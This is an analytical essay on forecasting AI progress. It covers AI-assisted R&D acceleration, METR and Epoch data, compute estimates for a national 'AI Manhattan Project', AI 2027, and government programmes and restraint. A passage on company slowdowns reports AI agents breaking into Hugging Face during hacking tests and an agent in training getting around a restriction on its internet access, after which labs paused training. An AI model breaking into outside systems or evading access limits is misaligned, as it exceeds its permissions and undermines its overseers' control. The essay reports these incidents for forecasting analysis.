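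Even if Anthropic's pace has doubled, the feedback may not be self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes the two with a "reproduction number", which is above 1 when each improvement leads to larger ones in later models. Progress can be fast while the number is below 1, and the number can rise above 1 before anyone sees an acceleration. A company might double its pace once, by giving every researcher a good assistant, and then continue at the new rate. A forecaster would then use a shorter doubling time but would not expect it to keep shrinking.

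In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Ramez Naam says he thinks a runaway acceleration is a long way off and that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He notes that even on tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models finished without human help only 86% of the time. Anthropic's figures included no research tasks that AI had completed autonomously. He also argues that each further gain takes more research, money and compute than the last, and in September he saw no sign that progress had sped up.

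METR's report weakens the last point, at least for Anthropic. His point about short tasks is good evidence against full automation, but AI doesn't have to work alone to speed up research, and METR found that most of the help came from assistants working with people. The argument about rising costs is harder to answer. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes a similar analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who think ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find. It also gives the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's reply that AI research resembles mathematics, where persistent machines went from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems within a few years. That comparison is most convincing for research with quick, clear tests, but many improvements to training need long and expensive experiments.

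Several forecasters moved their dates earlier after METR's report. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi finds 2027 possible but thinks some people are overreacting. That caution seems right, because the extrapolation relies on a change in the growth rate that has lasted about a year at one company. A baseline forecast should include a faster scenario, but the evidence is too limited to make it the central one.

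### New methods

A better training method can speed up progress even if AI had no part in finding it. But the recent trend already includes many such discoveries. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a method that cuts the required compute to a third provides one year of ordinary progress, so it justifies a faster forecast only if it comes on top of the usual discoveries.

Reasoning models were a larger change. They write out many intermediate steps before answering, and developers use reinforcement learning to train them to do this. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, in September 2024. Epoch dates the faster growth in its index from April 2024, five months earlier. Reasoning models therefore can't explain all of the speedup unless that date is slightly off, which is possible because there are so few leading models to plot.

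The faster growth has lasted for more than two years, so it is a change in slope rather than a single jump. Forecasters who fit a trend only to data from 2024 onward have already included this change, which a fit to earlier years would have missed. They also assume, perhaps without meaning to, that new methods will sustain the growth when the gains from reasoning run out.

It is hard to tell a single jump from a lasting change in pace while it is happening. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi observes that Anthropic's public models alone fit a single jump with the release of Claude Mythos, followed by growth at the old rate. When METR added three unreleased models, the line became steeper and a single jump no longer fitted.

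Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, treat the history of AI as a series of S-shaped curves, in which each family of methods grows slowly, then quickly, and then levels off. They estimate that the current wave was growing fastest around 2024 and will fade between 2035 and 2040 unless someone finds a fundamentally new method. The general idea fits the history of expert systems well, but the dates are weak because they come from counts of notable AI systems and research papers, not measurements of ability. The counts also end in 2023, before the estimated peak in growth. Until growth has clearly begun to slow, many S-curves with very different ceilings fit the same data.

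### When companies slow down on purpose

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning intended for deployment of its latest models, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, which had also discovered break-ins by its models, said on 31 August that it had stopped external hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

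OpenAI went further after an agent in training got around a restriction on its internet access on 20 September. By 25 September the company said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. It then shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. Outside testers have since used a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, so the pause did not keep newer models inside the company for long. But OpenAI may have finished most of that model's training before the pause, so their access doesn't show when full training resumed.

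Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on 12 September for the whole industry to slow down, but his company continued to train new models. The three unreleased models in METR's review finished training in July, August–September and September–October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Amodei has since written a second essay on the subject, which thezvi discusses in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but METR found that Anthropic was still moving at about twice its earlier pace in October.

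No public indicator shows a clear effect from any of these pauses, nor should we expect one to. If the time horizon doubles every four months, a complete two-week stop leaves it only about 8% lower than it would have been, a difference far too small for METR's tests to detect. On Epoch's index, two weeks of progress is about 0.6 points.

A longer pause at one company could also fail to show up in Epoch's index, which follows the best model from any company, because a competitor could take the lead. Conversely, delayed releases can make public scores level off while a company's internal models keep improving. All the leading companies would have to stop training for about four months to set the frontier back by one doubling.

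## Whether national programmes can still be left out, 2024 to 2026

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a count by Tom's Hardware after their first-quarter results. DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative cost just over $1 billion in its ten years, or roughly $3 billion at today's prices, which is about what the four companies plan to spend every day and a half.

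The comparison exaggerates the difference. DARPA was paying for research, while much of the $725 billion goes to buildings and chips for ordinary cloud customers. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, most of the world's AI computing power probably doesn't go to the companies building the most advanced models. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of it in 2025. But even a quarter of the four companies' spending would be about $180 billion a year, sixty times what DARPA spent in a decade.

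The best argument for still leaving national programmes out is that, unless a new programme is enormous, its budget will be very small compared with the spending that the trend already includes. The programmes of the 1980s also missed most of their AI goals, so a forecaster has little reason to assume that a new one will succeed.

The best argument for including national programmes is that a state can do things that can't be done with money alone. It can make competing companies combine their chips, give one project priority for electricity, and put the best researchers in the same building. Spending also improves ability more directly than it did with expert systems, because scaling laws link a language model's loss to compute, which its developers can buy. If much of the remaining work is laborious but routine, AI has become more like the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme, where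 the scientists knew roughly what they had to build.

### How big an "AI Manhattan Project" could be

In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated for Epoch AI how much compute such a project could gather. They did not recommend the project or predict that it would happen.

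The scenario assumes that the US government starts a national AI project, that companies pool their computing power, and that spending reaches the same share of the economy as the Manhattan Project or Apollo did at their peaks. Those shares were 0.4% and 0.8%, or about $122 billion and $244 billion a year in 2025.

Their first calculation uses the larger sum for three years, with 80% of it going to hardware. A dollar spent on Nvidia's H100 chip buys 2.2 × 10^10 operations a second, and they expected that figure to improve by 30% a year. The purchases add up to

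0.8 × 244 × 10^9 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × 2.2 × 10^10 ≈ 1.7 × 10^22 operations a second

For a 100-day training run, or 8.64 million seconds, Berg and Ho assumed that the chips achieve 40% of their top speed and that less precise arithmetic doubles that speed, which gives 1.2 × 10^29 operations. Their second calculation, based on Nvidia's sales to American companies, gives the equivalent of 27 million H100s and about 3 × 10^29 operations. Their headline figure of 2 × 10^29 lies between the two. Epoch had earlier judged a run of that size feasible by 2030, and Berg and Ho thought a project could reach it by the end of 2027.

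By one estimate, the national project's training run would be about two years ahead of the trend. If training compute without the project grows fourfold a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 operations in July 2025, the largest run at the end of 2027 will use about 1.5 × 10^28. The project's run would be 13 times larger than that trend predicts, or about 22 months ahead of it.

Hardly any of this lead comes from extra money. Berg and Ho noted that their Apollo-sized budget roughly matched what companies would spend anyway if Nvidia's sales kept growing, and the four companies' plans for 2026 are already three times as large. About half of the lead comes from pooling chips, which Berg and Ho thought would give the largest project four to five times as much compute. The rest comes from using a larger share of the pooled chips for a single training run, which leaves fewer for experiments and paying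 customers.

Berg and Ho thought that electricity would be less of an obstacle than chip supply. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average demand of 5.7. But the industry already planned to open 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could claim it under the Defense Production Act, which gives federal orders priority.

New construction is slower. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives four to five years for Meta's Hyperion data centre, about two years for a 1.2-gigawatt site in Texas, and two years for a major upgrade to a chip factory. A project that began in early 2027 could therefore do little at first except redistribute chips and power that companies had already ordered. Berg and Ho add that developers need time for trial runs before a very large one, however much money they have. They also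 warn that a government might start such a project during a war that could cut off the supply of chips, such as one over Taiwan.

### From extra compute to an earlier date

If training compute grows fivefold a year, a one-off tenfold gain would bring it to a given level about 1.4 years sooner (log(10)/log(5)). An ability would arrive early by less than that, because it also depends on better algorithms, which the extra chips don't supply at once. If compute instead grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency triples, their combined effect grows twelvefold a year, and the same tenfold gain would bring the ability only 11 months sooner.

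| Gain in the largest training run | Lead if compute grows 5-fold a year | Lead if compute grows 4-fold a year | Lead in ability, with algorithms also improving 3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5-fold, from pooling alone | 11 months | 13 months | 7 months |
| 10-fold | 17 months | 20 months | 11 months |
| 13-fold, Berg and Ho's full project | 19 months | 22 months | 12 months |

The last column combines the gain with fourfold growth in compute. Its figures could be too low, because pooling would also let researchers share their methods. Competing companies keep their best ideas secret, so several of them often pay to make the same discovery.

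Competitors also catch each other's mistakes, though. DeepMind, for example, corrected OpenAI's 2020 scaling law. A single national project might have kept building oversized models for longer.

Pooling would also take chips away from serving customers, whose payments help fund the next round of chip purchases. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them, so the lost sales would be large. I think a year is a reasonable central estimate for the full project, and half a year for simple pooling.

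### Forecasts that include governments

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that artificial general intelligence by 2027 was strikingly plausible. He extended trends in training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and expected developers to turn chatbots into agents that can work alone. He also predicted that the US government would have some form of AI project by 2027 or 2028, largely because he thought no start-up could protect such a technology from foreign spies. The project contributes little to his date, because it would begin at about the time he expected the AI to arrive anyway. His hardware estimate was, if anything, cautious. Using newer data, Berg and Ho found that a data centre of the size expected for about 2028 could train a model roughly ten times larger than he had estimated.

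*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gave governments a bigger role. Its scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese competitor, DeepCent. In mid-2026 China begins to nationalise its AI research. The country's best researchers gradually join DeepCent, which gets almost half of China's AI compute and over 80% of its new chips. A year later DeepCent is still progressing at half of OpenBrain's pace, mainly because all of China has 10% of the world's AI compute and OpenBrain alone has 20%.

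China gains more by stealing one of OpenBrain's models. Theft can bring a follower close to the leader, but it doesn't improve the best model. A forecast of when anyone will first reach an ability can therefore leave out a programme that only catches up, unless the threat makes the leader move faster.

The American president in the scenario decides against nationalising OpenBrain after advisers warn that doing so would destroy what makes the company valuable. By August 2027 officials have a contingency plan to seize other companies' data centres under the Defense Production Act and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share of the world's compute from 20% to 50%. This 2.5-fold gain equals about eight months of growth if compute grows fourfold a year.

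By then OpenBrain's own AI systems have sped up its algorithmic research 25-fold, so the plan looks minor by comparison. The hardware doesn't depend on the government either. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that the world's stock of AI chips will grow from the equivalent of 10 million H100s to 100 million in about three years, funded mostly by companies. For the United States, the scenario is close to a baseline forecast in which AI greatly speeds up AI research.

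A self-assessment of the scenario's 2025 predictions, made in early 2026, put progress on the measurable ones at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, with most of the qualitative ones on schedule. The scenario has AI coders surpass the best humans in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, that would take 35 months, until early 2028.

The grades cover a period before governments take dramatic action in the story, so they barely test its political predictions. The first large intervention was due in mid-2026, and late that year China's leading AI companies were still separate competitors.

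### What governments have funded

The closest thing to a new national programme is the US Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", but it defines the mission as speeding up the use of AI in science. The Department of Energy is to connect its supercomputers, government datasets, AI agents and robotic laboratories in one platform. The work depends on funding from Congress.

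FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that both chambers of Congress rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft would provide about $468 million for work related to the mission. About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and companies have promised another $2.5 billion, partly as computing time and access to their models. Darío Gil, who runs the mission, told FedScoop that it was "limited by funding".

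The Energy Department's own first-year spending is $434 million, according to UA.News' *US Department of Energy announces 12 AI grants worth $159 million*. Most of the 297 grants last nine months. The twelve larger ones, listed in the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), run for three years and average about $4.4 million a year each. One team will simulate a fusion reactor, another will design enzymes, and a third will use AI to manage underground reservoirs for geothermal energy.

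Even at $5 billion, the Genesis Mission is larger than Strategic Computing was, adjusted for inflation. If it succeeds, the results will mostly be discoveries in physics, chemistry and biology. It could eventually help AI through cheaper power or better chips, but it relies on companies for many of the models it uses. Forecasters can leave it out when predicting the best AI models, but not when predicting how AI will change science.

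Several other American announcements sound like research programmes because the Trump administration now calls AI "super intelligence". In October 2026 Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a Super Intelligence Force. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* says the force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and the federal government's role. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* notes that the force won't be a research laboratory.

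The Justice Department's Super Intelligence Task Force coordinates investigations and prosecutions, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. The Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, but The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* reports that the office's existing programmes continue unchanged.

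China's plans are harder to classify. Johnson (2025) argues in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* that general AI is a top priority in the Communist Party's technology planning. He points to the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which opened in 2020 with support from the city and the science ministry. But the best-known national plan, AI Plus, mostly sets adoption targets, which China could meet with today's models. Meta-Guide's *China's accelerated rise in AI power and global competition* gives these targets as above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030 for smart devices and AI agents.

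China also lacks the chips for a surprise through scale alone. In April 2026 Epoch AI's *Our latest work* gave a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into the country through 2025, about a third of its total compute. That puts the total at around two million. Even if the Chinese government had pooled every AI chip in the country, it would have had only slightly more compute than OpenAI, which had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 by Epoch AI's figures.

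A surprise from a different method is more plausible. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes a project in which a state research institute, Huawei and a local development zone are testing embodied AI, meaning agents that learn by interacting with real surroundings. The project's backers see embodied AI as another route to general AI and plan to extend the project nationwide. Japan made a similar bet on logic programming. Forecasters can't estimate the odds of success from past data, but they should not set them at zero.

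Europe's main effort is building computing capacity. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for up to five "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. If each chip matches three H100s, five sites would have 1.5 million H100-equivalents, fewer than OpenAI had before any of the sites opened. The gigafactories could help European researchers a great deal without advancing the frontier of AI.

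| Plan or body | Main purpose | Public money for research or computing | Likely effect on the best AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission (US) | Using AI in science | Over $5 billion committed | Small |
| Super Intelligence Force (US) | Policy advice and coordination | None announced | None directly |
| Justice Department task force (US) | Law enforcement | None announced | None directly |
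| Super Intelligence Office (US) | Existing military AI programmes | Existing budgets | Small |
| AI Plus (China) | Wider use of AI | Mainly concerns adoption | Small |
| Beijing institute and Wuhan project (China) | General AI by other methods | State-backed | Small, unless a new method works |
| Gigafactories (EU) | Shared computing capacity | €20 billion fund planned | Small |

None of these governments has pooled its companies' compute, the step that would matter most. A forecaster would probably notice if one did. The original Manhattan Project was secret, but a government would struggle to hide a data centre that uses more electricity than New York, or the takeover of several of the world's most valuable companies.

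### When governments hold AI back

A forecaster who leaves out national programmes usually leaves out government restraint as well, and can therefore predict advances too early. The main restraint already in force is the United States' limits on sales of advanced AI chips to China, which smuggling has weakened. On Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggled chips increased China's compute by about half. If compute grows fourfold a year, that increase equals three and a half months of growth. Stricter enforcement would widen the gap between the two countries, but it would not delay the best models as long as American companies build them.

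Regulation could slow the leaders themselves. Trump has resisted it, arguing that a slowdown could help Chinese companies, and in the safety accord signed at the White House in September 2026, technology executives promised to police themselves. But lawmakers face growing pressure from voters to curb AI, partly because of the Hugging Face break-in, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026). Because US policy depends so much on one president, it could change quickly.

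*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) finds that since 2017 China's government has moved back and forth between controlling AI and promoting growth, depending on how strong its leaders think the country's technology and economy are. A forecaster shouldn't assume that the present enthusiasm will last.

An international agreement would have the largest effect, but it looks unlikely soon. Trump said in late September that he did not want to work with Xi Jinping on governing AI, Cybernews reports. If the major powers agreed to freeze training compute in February 2027 while researchers kept improving algorithms threefold a year, combined growth in compute and algorithms would drop from twelvefold to threefold a year. The doubling time of the time horizon would lengthen from four months to about nine, and the horizon would reach year-long tasks in mid-2030 instead of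 mid-2028. The delay would be longer if the freeze also covered the computers that researchers use for experiments.

That is a delay of almost two years, compared with the one year that Berg and Ho's full project might save. The difference would be larger for more distant goals, because a freeze changes the slope. If a forecaster gives the project, for illustration, a 20% chance and the freeze a 10% chance, each shifts the average date by a little over two months, in opposite directions, so they almost cancel. Someone who adjusts for a crash programme but not for restraint will therefore tend to forecast too early.

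The same government could do both at once. In one of AI 2027's two endings, the United States merges its leading AI projects, which gives OpenBrain more computing power. It also brings in outside researchers, and the company switches to a design that people can monitor more easily.
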